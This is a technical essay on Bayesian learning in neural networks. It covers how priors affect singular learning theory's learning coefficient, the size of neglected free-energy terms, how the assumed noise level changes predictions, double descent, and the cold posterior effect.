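For data from the training source, this is a substantial answer to the charge that priors are arbitrary. Doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior does not change the rate $\lambda/n$ at which the Bayesian prediction approaches its best possible loss. However, the theorem does not make all predictions independent of the prior. In the model with $w_1+w_2=1$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and the expected excess loss is about $1/(2n)$ whether the prior variances are equal or in the ratio 9 to 1. The prediction at (1, 0) is still 0.5 with equal variances and 0.9 with the 9 to 1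 ratio. This difference doesn't affect $\lambda$ because the source never produces that input.

### A prior that does change λ

The condition on the prior density is easy to break. Take a loss with $L(w)-L_0=w_1^2w_2^2$, where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The best weights form a cross, because the loss is minimal whenever either weight is zero. Under a uniform prior,

$$\zeta(z)=\left(\int_0^1 w^{2z}\,dw\right)^2=\frac{1}{(2z+1)^2}$$

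so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. Now take a prior with density $|w_1w_2|$, which is zero everywhere on the cross. The zeta function becomes

$$\zeta(z)=\left(\int_0^1 2w^{2z+1}\,dw\right)^2=\frac{1}{(z+1)^2}$$

and $\lambda$ is 1. Under the uniform prior, the probability of drawing weights with a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum is about 5.6 per cent. Under the other prior it is about 0.1 per cent. Both learners eventually reach the minimum loss, but the second has twice the expected excess loss and so needs about twice as much data to get equally close. Collecting more data does not remove this factor of two.

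A prior can also lower $\lambda$ by concentrating density on the cross. If the density is proportional to $|w_1w_2|^k$ with $k>-1$, then $\lambda=(k+1)/2$. With $k=-1/2$, for example, the density is infinite on the cross and $\lambda=1/4$. The modeller can get any positive value of $\lambda$ by choosing $k$, so in this case the objection that the result depends on the prior is correct.

The introductory post *neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* states the condition more loosely, requiring the prior to have non-zero support on the singularities, the points where the set of best weights is not smooth. That wording could mislead. The density $|w_1w_2|$ gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the cross, so many mathematicians would say that the cross lies in its support, but using this density as the prior doubles $\lambda$.

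Jeffreys' prior, a well-known default, also breaks the condition. It is attractive because it does not depend on how the modeller parameterises the model. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's predicted distribution changes as the weights move. At a singularity, the weights can move in some direction without changing that distribution to first order. The matrix then has a zero eigenvalue, so its determinant and the prior density are both zero. Watanabe says this may be important.

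The single neuron $f(x)=w_1\tanh(w_2x)$ shows the effect when the noise is Gaussian with fixed variance and the true function is zero. Near the origin, the excess loss is proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$, so a prior with positive density gives $\lambda=1/2$. Jeffreys' prior is zero whenever either weight is zero, and it raises $\lambda$ to 1, which is the value $d/2$ for an ordinary two-weight model with no singularity. This supposedly neutral prior therefore removes the whole advantage that singular learning theory attributes to the neuron. The problem is worse in a ReLU network, where the freedom to rescale each neuron makes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix zero at every weight setting, so Jeffreys' prior is not a probability distribution.

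Engineers usually draw initial weights from Gaussian or uniform distributions, and rarely from anything like $|w_1w_2|$. A Gaussian meets the condition wherever the best weights lie, while a uniform distribution meets it only if its range includes them. For these common priors, the more serious question is how much data it takes for the $\lambda\log n$ term to matter more than the bounded terms.

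### How large the bounded terms can be

Suppose that two regions of weight space fit 50,000 training examples equally well. The first has a learning coefficient $\lambda$ that is lower by 5, and the second has weights whose squared length is lower by 200. Levine points out that the free-energy formula also applies to each region separately, with its own local $\lambda$. The first region's lower $\lambda$ therefore reduces its free energy by $5\log 50{,}000$, or about 54 nats.

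A Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\alpha$ favours the second region by $200/(2\alpha^2)$ nats. If $\alpha=1$, that is 100 nats, and the second region leads by 46. If $\alpha=2$, it is 25 nats, and the first region leads by 29. Either lead corresponds to odds of more than a trillion to one, and the preferred region switches at $\alpha\approx1.36$. This is consistent with the theorem, since with $\alpha=1$ the region with the lower $\lambda$ does eventually win, but only after about 485 million examples.

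A difference of 200 in squared length is not extreme, since under a standard Gaussian prior the squared length of the weight vector in Zhang and colleagues' network typically varies by about 1,800 between draws. The assumption that the regions fit equally well matters a lot, however. A difference of only 0.001 nats in average training loss adds up to 50 nats over 50,000 examples, nearly as much as the difference in $\lambda$. The regions may also differ in the constant that multiplies their volume, which is another bounded term.

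"Bounded" here means bounded as $n$ grows for a fixed model. The bound can still be large, and it can grow with the number of weights. A linear model with 10,000 weights shows how much this can matter, because its average results have exact formulas. In this example, every input number is 1 or −1, balanced so that the data are equally informative about every weight, the noise variance is 1, and the true weights are typical of the prior. The learning coefficient is $d/2=5{,}000$ for any Gaussian prior. The table compares the exact average results with the leading terms. The complexity cost is the free energy minus $nL_n(w_0)$.

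| Prior variance of each weight | Training examples | Exact complexity cost (nats) | $\lambda\log n$ (nats) | Exact excess loss | $\lambda/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 46,052 | 46,052 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 54,099 | 54,099 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 3,466 | 46,052 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 8,959 | 54,099 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With a prior variance of 1, the leading term of the free energy is almost exact. With a variance of 0.0001, it is about six times too large even after 50,000 examples, because the "bounded" terms subtract about 45,000 nats. The smaller variance is the more natural choice because it keeps the variance of the model's output at 1, much as the Gaussian-process scaling does for wide networks.

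The formula for the excess loss, $\lambda/n$, is more accurate. After 50,000 examples, it is within about 30 per cent of the exact value under either prior. After 10,000, it is too high by a factor of 1.4 under the wide prior and 2.5 under the narrow one. The free energy adds up losses from the first example onwards, including the early ones that $\lambda/n$ describes badly, while the excess loss depends only on the current stage of learning. So a poor prediction of the free energy does not imply a poor prediction of generalisation error. The table does not establish how singular networks behave, but it shows that a correct theorem can give a poor approximation even with a dataset of realistic size.

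### The 2026 dispute about the leading terms

Participants in a 2026 forum discussion under the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagreed mainly about the size of the bounded terms. A reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why SGD generalises in networks with more weights than they seem to need. A defender of the theory said it had not, and made the same distinction as Murfet between possible and actual generalisation. Another participant added that the theory shows that neural network priors strongly favour some solutions over others, but not why those priors are good.

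A critic then raised Skalse's objection to the limit of infinite data, adding that overparameterised networks are in the opposite situation because they have many weights and comparatively few examples. The critic also doubted that the weights computing a given function usually form a small region around one point, as a local learning coefficient suggests, but in a later edit allowed that something similar might hold under mean-field scaling.

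The defender answered that the mean of a random variable is also an idealised quantity, yet nobody calls it a theory of infinite data. Most of the mathematics in singular learning theory deals with the gap between the expected loss $L$ and the loss $L_n$ on a training set. Scientists use asymptotic formulas successfully throughout physics and statistics, and the defender thinks only experiments can show when one applies. The defender said that many examples in Watanabe's textbooks show the predicted effects without enormous datasets.

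The critic accepted that using the formulas with finite data is not wrong in principle. But the critic predicted that, in most reasonable cases, a Bayesian neural network would start to generalise correctly at a much smaller $n$ than the one at which $\lambda\log n$ outweighs the supposedly smaller terms. The critic was confident about this for infinitely wide networks and fairly confident for mildly overparameterised ones, and invited the defender to predict the opposite. The prediction depends on differences in posterior probability between functions that fit the data equally well, since a bounded term that is the same for all of them does not affect which is most probable.

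The critic also argued that experiments are not the only way to decide, since theorists can work out particular cases exactly, as with the linear model above, or estimate the size of the neglected terms. This seems right. The linear example supports the critic's suspicion about the free energy, but it does not confirm the prediction, because all directions in that model are alike and no two functions compete for the posterior in the way the critic had in mind. The defender's small examples are also limited, because a formula that works for a model with a few dozen weights may fail for one with millions.

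The critic preferred a version of Bayesian learning that keeps only networks whose outputs lie within a fixed distance of the labels. The expansion in $\lambda$ is of little use for understanding this version.

### The case of modular addition

Dmitry Vaintrob, whom the critic named as a collaborator on a related unpublished argument, claims in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the leading terms are wrong for modular addition, a well-studied task. In it, a network learns to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Networks trained on this task often fit their training data early and generalise only much later, a delay called grokking.

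Vaintrob's argument relies on a mean-field analysis of Bayesian learning on this task with squared-error loss. To a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are independent draws from one fixed distribution under the posterior. The network gets roughly the right answer because the errors of many neurons average out. The leading term of the free energy then comes from the whole population of neurons, each contributing a certain number of degrees of freedom, rather than from the neighbourhood of any singular point. According to Vaintrob, experiments that approximate the posterior with noisy SGD confirm the analysis.

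He adds that the resulting coefficient is not a rational number, whereas Watanabe's $\lambda$ always is. This difference can't be used as a test, because no measurement can tell a rational number from an irrational one very close to it. A more useful difference is that the mean-field coefficient depends on the distribution of weights across all the neurons. That distribution balances the prior against the data, so we would expect the prior to affect the leading term. Watanabe's theorem rules this out in the limit where the theorem applies.

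The two results are compatible because they apply to different amounts of data. Vaintrob says that the mean-field prediction holds, in an idealised version, as long as the amount of data is less than some exponential function of the number of neurons. Watanabe's theorem applies in a limit beyond that threshold. If the threshold were 2 to the power of the number of neurons, a network with 100 neurons would reach it at about 10<sup>30</sup> examples. Vaintrob accepts the theorem but concludes that it is of little use for networks of realistic size.

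Vaintrob also complains that the theorem requires exact singularities. For example, a single weight with an excess loss of $w^4$ has $\lambda=1/4$. Adding $0.001w^2$ gives the loss ordinary curvature and raises $\lambda$ to 1/2, but the added term hardly affects the posterior until $n$ approaches a million. For smaller training sets, 1/4 is the better description, even though the theorem gives 1/2. So an approximate singularity can still be informative, as Vaintrob agrees it sometimes is, but the justification has to come from a calculation at the relevant $n$, not from the theorem.

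Vaintrob thinks that such a rescue fails for a second example, a linear network that represents a matrix as a product of two others. Singular learning theory makes an interesting prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In weight matrices from trained networks, he says, most of the singular values roughly follow a power law $i^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0.3 and 0.5. If $a=0.4$, the thousandth value is 0.063 and the two-thousandth is 0.048, so no natural cut-off separates "large" values from "zero" ones. He reports that treating the values below any chosen cut-off as zero gives the wrong growth of the free energy with $n$. He allows that this conclusion might not apply to real networks if the values that do not follow the power law matter most, or if factorising one matrix is a poor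 model of learning.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling from a tempered posterior. They use a relation given by Levine, in which weights drawn from the posterior at temperature $T=\log n$ have an average total training loss $nL_n(w)$ roughly $\lambda\log n$ above the minimum. With 50,000 examples the temperature is about 10.8, so the samples spread much more widely than samples from the ordinary posterior. If the leading term dominates, the estimate of $\lambda$ should stay the same when the temperature or the size of the training set changes moderately. Vaintrob says that in the cases of interest the estimates do not stabilise in the way the theory predicts. The critic in the forum discussion also suspected that some estimates of $\lambda$ are not close to the true value.

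Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery nevertheless found that, on modular addition, the estimates follow the description length of the algorithm the network has learned, and differ between networks that generalise and networks that memorise. Vaintrob interprets the estimate as a heat capacity, a quantity from physics that measures how the average loss responds to temperature. That interpretation is valid whether or not a singularity explains the number, so the estimate's usefulness is not evidence that $\lambda\log n$ dominates the free energy.

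According to the theory, as $n$ grows, the posterior should jump from simple solutions with a higher loss to more complex ones with a lower loss. Murfet and his colleagues looked for corresponding stages of learning in transformers with about three million weights, trained on text. They found four or five, most of them barely visible in the loss. Murfet told AXRP that even small systems could have failed to show such stages, because the theory does not give the lower-order terms. He also said that nobody had justified applying results about a posterior with more data to a network trained for longer, and that it was unclear whether the prediction applies to very large models. Levine reports that researchers have since used related estimators to identify tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights. That work extends the measurements to larger networks,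 but it doesn't test how the terms of the free energy compare.

For modular addition, theorists do not yet know exactly which solutions have the smallest learning coefficient. Networks trained on the task often represent numbers as waves, with each neuron using a single frequency. Levine asks whether, among the exact fits near such a solution, all those with the smallest local $\lambda$ have this form. The question is open even for addition modulo 5 in a network with nine hidden neurons.

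## How the assumed noise level changes predictions

The noise level does not affect the learning coefficient, but it changes what a Bayesian learner predicts from a finite training set. In Gaussian regression, the average prediction depends on the noise variance only through its ratio to the prior variance.

### The ratio of noise variance to prior variance

Take a model whose output is linear in its weights, $f(x;w)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of fixed features of the input. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs, and $y$ the vector of labels. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and an independent Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$ on each weight, the most probable weights minimise the same sum as in weight decay, $\lVert y-\Phi w\rVert^2+\rho\lVert w\rVert^2$. The posterior is Gaussian here, so its mean lies at the minimum:

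$$\bar w=(\Phi^\top\Phi+\rho I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y,\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}$$

Doubling the noise variance, halving the prior variance, or raising the likelihood's temperature from 1 to 2 changes the mean prediction in the same way. Fortuin's version of tempering multiplies both variances by the temperature $T$, so it does not change the mean.

The rule covers only the overall scale of the prior. In the earlier model with $w_1+w_2=1$, the prediction at (1, 0) depended on the ratio of the two prior variances. Changing the noise level scales both weights by the same factor, so it cannot reproduce the effect of changing that ratio.

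Predicted uncertainty depends on the sizes of the noise and prior variances as well as their ratio, $\rho$. The posterior covariance of the weights is $\sigma^2(\Phi^\top\Phi+\rho I)^{-1}$, so multiplying both variances by 100 leaves every mean prediction unchanged but makes the predicted standard deviations ten times larger. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* describes a related difficulty in wide linear networks. When a simpler distribution is fitted to the posterior, it tends to revert towards the prior as the network widens. Lowering the temperature counteracts this, but no single rule for lowering it recovers both the predictive mean and the predictive variance.

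For networks that are not linear in their weights there is no such formula, but the effect of a small change in temperature has an exact expression. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, gives it for any quantity $g(w)$, such as the output at a new input, with $\beta=1/T$:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb E_\beta[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta\big(g,\log p(D\mid w)\big)$$

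A prediction is sensitive to the temperature if posterior draws that fit the data better also tend to predict higher or lower values. In the one-weight network with ten labels that average 1 and both variances equal to 1, the covariance between the weight and the log-likelihood is 0.083, so raising $\beta$ by 10 per cent should raise the estimated weight by about 0.008. The exact change is from 0.909 to 0.917. Anyone with samples from a network's posterior can make the same check without sampling again at another temperature.

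### One weight, with the right and wrong ratio

Suppose that every input has size 1, the true weight is 1 and the true noise variance is 1. The estimate falls short of the true weight by $\rho/(n+\rho)$ on average, and its variance is $n/(n+\rho)^2$. The expected squared error is the square of the shortfall plus the variance:

$$\frac{\rho^2+n}{(n+\rho)^2}$$

| Training examples | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=10$ | $\rho=100$ |
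|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.275 | 0.827 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00108 | 0.0091 |

The best ratio is the true noise variance divided by the squared true weight, which is 1 at every $n$. With ten examples, assuming ten times too much noise triples the error. With 1,000 examples, the same mistake adds 8 per cent, and it takes a ratio of 100 to increase the error greatly. When $n$ is large, the shortfall adds more error than the noise does once $\rho$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, which is about 32 for 1,000 examples.

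Assuming no noise makes predictions only 10 per cent worse here, even with ten examples. The effect is this small only because the model has one weight, which the data determine well.

These figures are for the posterior mean. The expected error of a single draw from the posterior is larger by the posterior variance. With $\sigma^2=\alpha^2=1$ and ten examples, the mean has an error of 0.091 and a single draw has 0.182. The error doubles in this way whenever the assumed prior and noise level are the ones that generated the data. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) uses this relation to estimate the best achievable error of networks from single draws.

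Now suppose the modeller assumes $\sigma^2=\alpha^2=0.01$. The ratio is still 1, so the posterior mean is unchanged, but the squared error of a single draw falls to 0.092. The posterior is overconfident because its variance is 0.0009 while the squared error of its mean is 0.091. Yet a theorist who compares trained networks with single posterior draws would see an improvement. Whether a change of noise level "improves generalisation" therefore depends on whether the error is measured for one sampled network or for the average prediction.

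### Many weights and the interpolation peak

With many weights, the formula applies separately to each independent direction in weight space, with the number of examples $n$ replaced by $s$, the sum of the squared inputs along that direction. If $s=0.01$, the data contain very little information about the direction, and the error is 100 with $\rho=0$ and 0.99 with $\rho=1$. Setting the weight to zero would give an error of 1. A learner that assumes no noise does far worse because it treats tiny differences between noisy labels as evidence about the weight.

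Such directions are common near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough weights to fit every training label. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) likens the threshold to a phase transition at which the variance of the estimates diverges. Test error often peaks there and falls again in larger models, a pattern called double descent.

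A linear model with 100 weights shows how the peak depends on $\rho$. The squared true weights add up to about 1, so they average about 0.01. The noise variance is 0.1 and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, which makes the best ratio 0.1/0.01 = 10. The table gives the average squared error of the mean prediction, excluding noise in the test labels, calculated from a formula for large random datasets. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

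| Training examples | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=10$ | $\rho=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.55 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.27 |

With $\rho=0.1$, doubling the data from 50 to 100 examples makes the predictions much worse. With the best ratio, the error falls steadily, without a peak. A ratio a hundred times too small multiplies the error by nearly six at the threshold, but has little effect at 50 or 1,000 examples. With a ratio a hundred times too large, there is no peak, but the model learns slowly throughout.

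Infinitely wide networks under the Gaussian-process scaling behave in much the same way, because their mean prediction has the same form:

$$\bar f(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\rho I)^{-1}y$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs and $k(x)$ those between $x$ and each training input, both for a prior variance of 1. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) derives a best ratio that depends on the noise level but not on the amount of data. At that ratio, error only falls as data are added. *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (2022) likewise notes that the best regularisation can remove the peak. When the assumed noise is too small, *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* predicts plateaux where more data barely reduce the error, and several peaks if the inputs have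 many dimensions. Simulations agreed with both predictions.

The right noise level depends on more than the error in the labels. In one experiment in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment*, the labels had no noise, but the part of the target function that the kernel could not represent acted as noise and produced a peak at a ratio of 0.01. A theorist can therefore underestimate the noise level that the model needs, even when they know the labels are perfect.

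*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tests for the peak in convolutional networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-10. It compares ordinary SGD, which approximates the best fit with no prior, with predictions averaged over SGLD samples from a posterior with a Gaussian prior and $T=1$. With a fifth of the training labels randomised, SGD's test loss peaked sharply near the threshold, while the averaged prediction had no pronounced peak. With all the labels randomised, at one width near the peak, the test loss was 8.659 nats for SGD and 2.303 for the averaged prediction.

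The second number is $\log 10$, the loss from giving each of the ten classes equal probability. If each of the 80 sampled networks had put nearly all its probability on a random class, their average would still have been uneven enough to add about 0.06 nats to this loss. So each network must have given the classes nearly equal probability, and the peak probably disappeared mostly because of the noise that the posterior allowed, not the averaging. The comparison keeps the temperature at 1, so it does not show how the peak would return as the temperature falls.

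A Bayesian learner can also show double descent. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) attributes the second fall in error to the prior on the weights within each model. That prior can keep predictions good in very large models, even though Bayesian model comparison favours smaller ones.

### Predictions from statistical physics

Real networks have finite width, and physicists have derived formulas for their test error that contain the temperature and the prior variances explicitly. In this work $T$ takes the place of the noise variance, and the prior variance of the weights in a layer is $1/\lambda_\ell$ (these $\lambda$s have nothing to do with the learning coefficient). For one hidden layer, the mean prediction is approximately

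$$\bar f(x)=k(x)^\top\Big(K+\frac{T\lambda_1}{\bar Q}I\Big)^{-1}y$$

where $\lambda_1$ belongs to the output weights and $\bar Q$ is a single number that rescales the kernel. In an infinitely wide network $\bar Q=1$, and the ratio is $\rho=T\lambda_1$ as before. At finite width, the theory finds $\bar Q$ by minimising a free energy that depends on the labels, and in which $\lambda_1$ also appears separately from the product $T\lambda_1$. Two settings with the same ratio can then give different mean predictions, so the simple rule fails for finite networks.

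Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extended this approach to deep networks and compared its predictions with posterior samples. Most of their networks had 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten hidden layers. The tasks were separating zeros from ones in MNIST and cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and a synthetic linear problem. At $T=0.1$ the predicted test error closely matched the measured error, whereas the infinite-width formula became less accurate as depth increased. In the synthetic problem with the smooth erf activation, the largest mismatch was between 5 and 8 per cent.

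The theory failed more seriously for ReLU networks with six or more layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 examples per neuron at $T=0.01$. The samplers first settled into a state that looked like equilibrium and agreed with the theory. They later moved to a state with lower training and test error, in some cases only after millions of updates, and never went back. Four different sampling algorithms gave the same result. The posterior therefore generalises better than the theory predicts in this setting, although a shorter experiment would have seemed to confirm the theory.

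They also tested mean-field scaling, which divides the temperature by the width. On cars and planes, networks with four hidden layers had a much lower test error than under the standard scaling. Almost all of the improvement came from less variation between posterior draws, while the error of the mean prediction stayed similar. Their formula explains this, because at low temperature, rescaling the kernel barely changes the mean prediction but multiplies the variance.

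Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) had earlier varied the temperature and the priors more systematically in *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action*. They sampled networks with one hidden layer and measured the average error of individual draws. The theory matched the measurements except for small deviations in narrow networks. On MNIST, a lower temperature always gave a lower test error. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, whether $T=0.03$ or $T=0.1$ was better depended on the width. They concluded that fitting the training data perfectly is not always best. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) similarly reports the lowest generalisation error at intermediate temperatures and, at low temperatures, overfitting like that of gradient descent.

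Narrowing the prior on the output weights improved test error at every network width tried. This may not be evidence for a narrow prior, because the test error includes the variance between draws. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, shows that at zero temperature the mean prediction of a network with one hidden layer does not depend on $\lambda_1$, which sets how narrow this prior is. Only the variance falls as $\lambda_1$ grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ when $\lambda_1$ is large. At that temperature, someone who averaged the predictions of many draws would gain nothing from the narrower prior.

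Ariosto also gives a condition for when a finite network should beat its infinite-width counterpart at zero temperature. With $P$ training examples, it should do so if

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{P}\,y^\top K^{-1}y<1$$

The left-hand side averages 1 when the labels come from the infinite network's own prior, so finite width helps if the labels are less surprising under that prior than labels drawn from it are on average. In the 2024 experiments, finite networks had lower errors than the infinite-width prediction on MNIST and higher ones on CIFAR-10. But the left-hand side is proportional to $\lambda_1$, so choosing a different prior variance can reverse the conclusion about finite width for the same data.

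The effect of the first-layer prior depends on the activation function. In a ReLU network, rescaling the first-layer weights only rescales the output, so at infinite width the mean depends on the product of $T$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$. With erf, $\lambda_0$ also changes the shape of the kernel, so its effect doesn't reduce to that product. Baglioni and colleagues' 2024 theory predicts that a narrower first-layer prior always helps on MNIST, but that an intermediate $\lambda_0$ works best on CIFAR-10. They did not check this prediction against sampled networks.

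These results partly support the objection. The best temperature and prior depend on the dataset, so nobody can fix them without looking at data. Once they are fixed, though, the theory makes predictions about test error that could have been wrong, and they are usually right for networks of moderate depth. The networks in these tests are samples from a posterior, so the agreement is not direct evidence about networks trained by SGD.

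### Accepting anything within a tolerance

A Gaussian likelihood always prefers a closer fit, however small the remaining error. The critic in the 2026 forum discussion preferred a likelihood that accepts every function within a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the labels:

$$p(D\mid w)\propto\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |f(x_i;w)-y_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

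The posterior is then the prior restricted to the weights whose errors are small enough. The 0–1 likelihood for classification works the same way, except that the weights must give correct labels rather than small errors.

Let the loss $L(w)$ be the probability that the network misses a new label by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose that all networks in a region of weight space with prior probability $P_0>0$ stay within $\varepsilon$ of the label on every possible example, so their loss is zero. Then the prior probability of a loss of at most $c$ is at least $P_0$ for every $c>0$. The volume definition of $\lambda$ divides the logarithm of this probability by $\log c$ and lets $c$ go to zero. The numerator stays between $\log P_0$ and zero while $\log c$ goes to minus infinity, so $\lambda=0$. The free energy therefore has no $\lambda\log n$ term and only rises towards a limit of at most $\log(1/P_0)$,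 which the prior determines.

This prior probability, $P_0$, also limits the number of mistakes. Let $Q_n$ be the prior probability of the weights that label the first $n$ examples correctly. A random draw from the posterior after $n$ examples mislabels the next one with probability $1-Q_{n+1}/Q_n$, which is at most $\log(Q_n/Q_{n+1})$. Summing these bounds shows that the expected number of mistakes over the whole sequence is at most $\log(1/P_0)$. If $P_0=10^{-100}$, the limit is about 230 mistakes, or 2.3 per cent of 10,000 examples. If another prior gives the same region a probability of $10^{-1000}$, the limit rises to 23 per cent. The explanation therefore depends on the region's prior probability and does not use the learning coefficient.

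In the one-weight network with a true weight of 1, noise-free labels and a tolerance of 0.1, all weights between 0.9 and 1.1 fit the labels within the tolerance. This range has a prior probability of 4.8 per cent if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 2.5 per cent if it is 3. Further labels at the same input never narrow the range, so the prior's influence is permanent. However, the prior cannot move the prediction at that input by more than the tolerance.

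The tolerance is an assumption about noise. If the labels have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, a tolerance of 0.1 soon rules out every setting of the weights as examples are added. A very large tolerance accepts functions that capture no pattern in the data.

Gaussian likelihoods also have a link between prior mass and fit. Suppose the posterior is proportional to $e^{-BL_n(w)}p(w)$, where $L_n$ is now half the average squared training error and $B=n/\sigma^2$. If weights with a training loss of at most $\varepsilon$ have prior probability $p_\varepsilon$, the average training loss under the posterior is at most

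$$\varepsilon+\frac{1}{B}\log\frac{1}{p_\varepsilon}$$

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves a version of this for very wide networks. With 10,000 examples and $p_\varepsilon=e^{-100}$, the second term is 0.01 if $\sigma^2=1$ and 0.001 if $\sigma^2=0.1$. Assuming less noise forces the posterior to fit the training data more closely, but whether this improves predictions depends on which functions make up this part of the prior.

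### When no noise level is right

In the examples so far, there was a correct noise level, even if the modeller assumed a different one. When the model is misspecified, there may be no correct level. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen constructed a simple case in which ordinary Bayesian regression predicts badly, although the model contains the best linear predictor. About half the data points are "easy", with all features and the label exactly zero. The others follow a linear rule with ordinary Gaussian noise. The model wrongly assumes that the noise variance is the same for every point.

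Easy points lower the estimated noise. If the noise variance is 1 at the other points, the overall average is 0.5. The easy points contain no information about the weights, so the learner uses a ratio half as large as it should be where the weights matter. This alone would usually increase the error only slightly. In the example with 100 weights and 100 training examples, halving the best ratio raises the error from 0.27 to 0.29.

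The greater problem is that Bayesian inference favours good probability predictions, and averaging over poor weight settings can produce them. Suppose the true function is zero. The best single setting has all weights at zero and a noise variance of 0.5, and its average loss is 1.07 nats per example. Now suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the posterior is spread widely over the weights. Every weight setting predicts zero at the easy points, so the predicted variance there is 0.01. At the other points, disagreement between the settings can raise the predicted variance to 1, the correct value, and the average loss then falls to 0.02 nats per example.

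A model with many superfluous features can fit the noisy labels closely while its predictions for new inputs remain uncertain. The posterior therefore favours such models, and their regression functions follow the noise. The averaged prediction describes the uncertainty in the labels better, but its squared error is worse.

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, which they learn from the data. With fixed variances, this has the same effect on the weights as replacing $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2/\eta$, so the ratio becomes $\rho=\sigma^2/(\eta\alpha^2)$. In the simple case where easy points halve the noise estimate, $\eta=1/2$ restores the right ratio. Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the training examples in order and chooses the $\eta$ with the smallest total

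$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{w\sim p_\eta(w\mid D_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]$$

where $D_{i-1}$ contains the examples before the $i$-th. The score averages the losses of individual draws, whereas the marginal likelihood uses the loss of their averaged prediction. In Gaussian regression, a draw's expected squared error is the error of the mean plus the posterior variance, so disagreement between draws now counts against a setting. In their experiments, the learned exponent largely removed the overfitting.

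Researchers can use the training data to detect a harmful noise level and find a better one, which partly answers the complaint that the level is arbitrary. This helps less in explaining trained networks, because ordinary training does not include a search for $\eta$. The correction also uses an exponent below 1, which means a temperature above 1, so this kind of misspecification cannot explain why cold posteriors, with temperatures below 1, sometimes predict better.

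## Experiments that vary temperature and prior in Bayesian neural networks

In the cold posterior effect, a neural network's cold posterior predicts better than its ordinary posterior, which has $T=1$. This is a problem because, if the true function is a random draw from the prior and the labels follow the likelihood, no predictions have a lower average log loss over such draws than those of the ordinary posterior. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.

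Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, confirmed on small ReLU networks with ten neurons per layer that $T=1$ predicted best when the data were generated from the same prior and likelihood used for inference. If a lower temperature predicts better on real data, then the prior, the likelihood or the sampling must be at fault. But $T=1$ predicting best does not show that the prior is good, because a prior can be bad in a way that changing the temperature cannot correct.

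### Better predictions at low temperatures

Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and a network with convolutional and LSTM layers to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Every weight had a standard Gaussian prior. To sample the posterior, they added momentum and random noise to SGD, so that the weights kept moving through regions of high probability instead of settling at one point. They applied the temperature to the whole posterior, as in Fortuin's version, so setting $T=0.1$ amounts to counting every training example ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten.

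On CIFAR-10, the average prediction of 27 sampled networks improved clearly once the temperature $T$ fell below 0.1, and at $T=0.0001$ it was still better than at $T=1$. At $T=1$, the average did worse than a single network trained by SGD, which classified 92.22 per cent of the test images correctly. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Other researchers had already used cold posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T=1$.

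They looked for faults in the sampling and found none that explained the effect. On the small networks, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower method that corrects its own errors. Temperatures below 1 were best for every batch size from 32 to 256.

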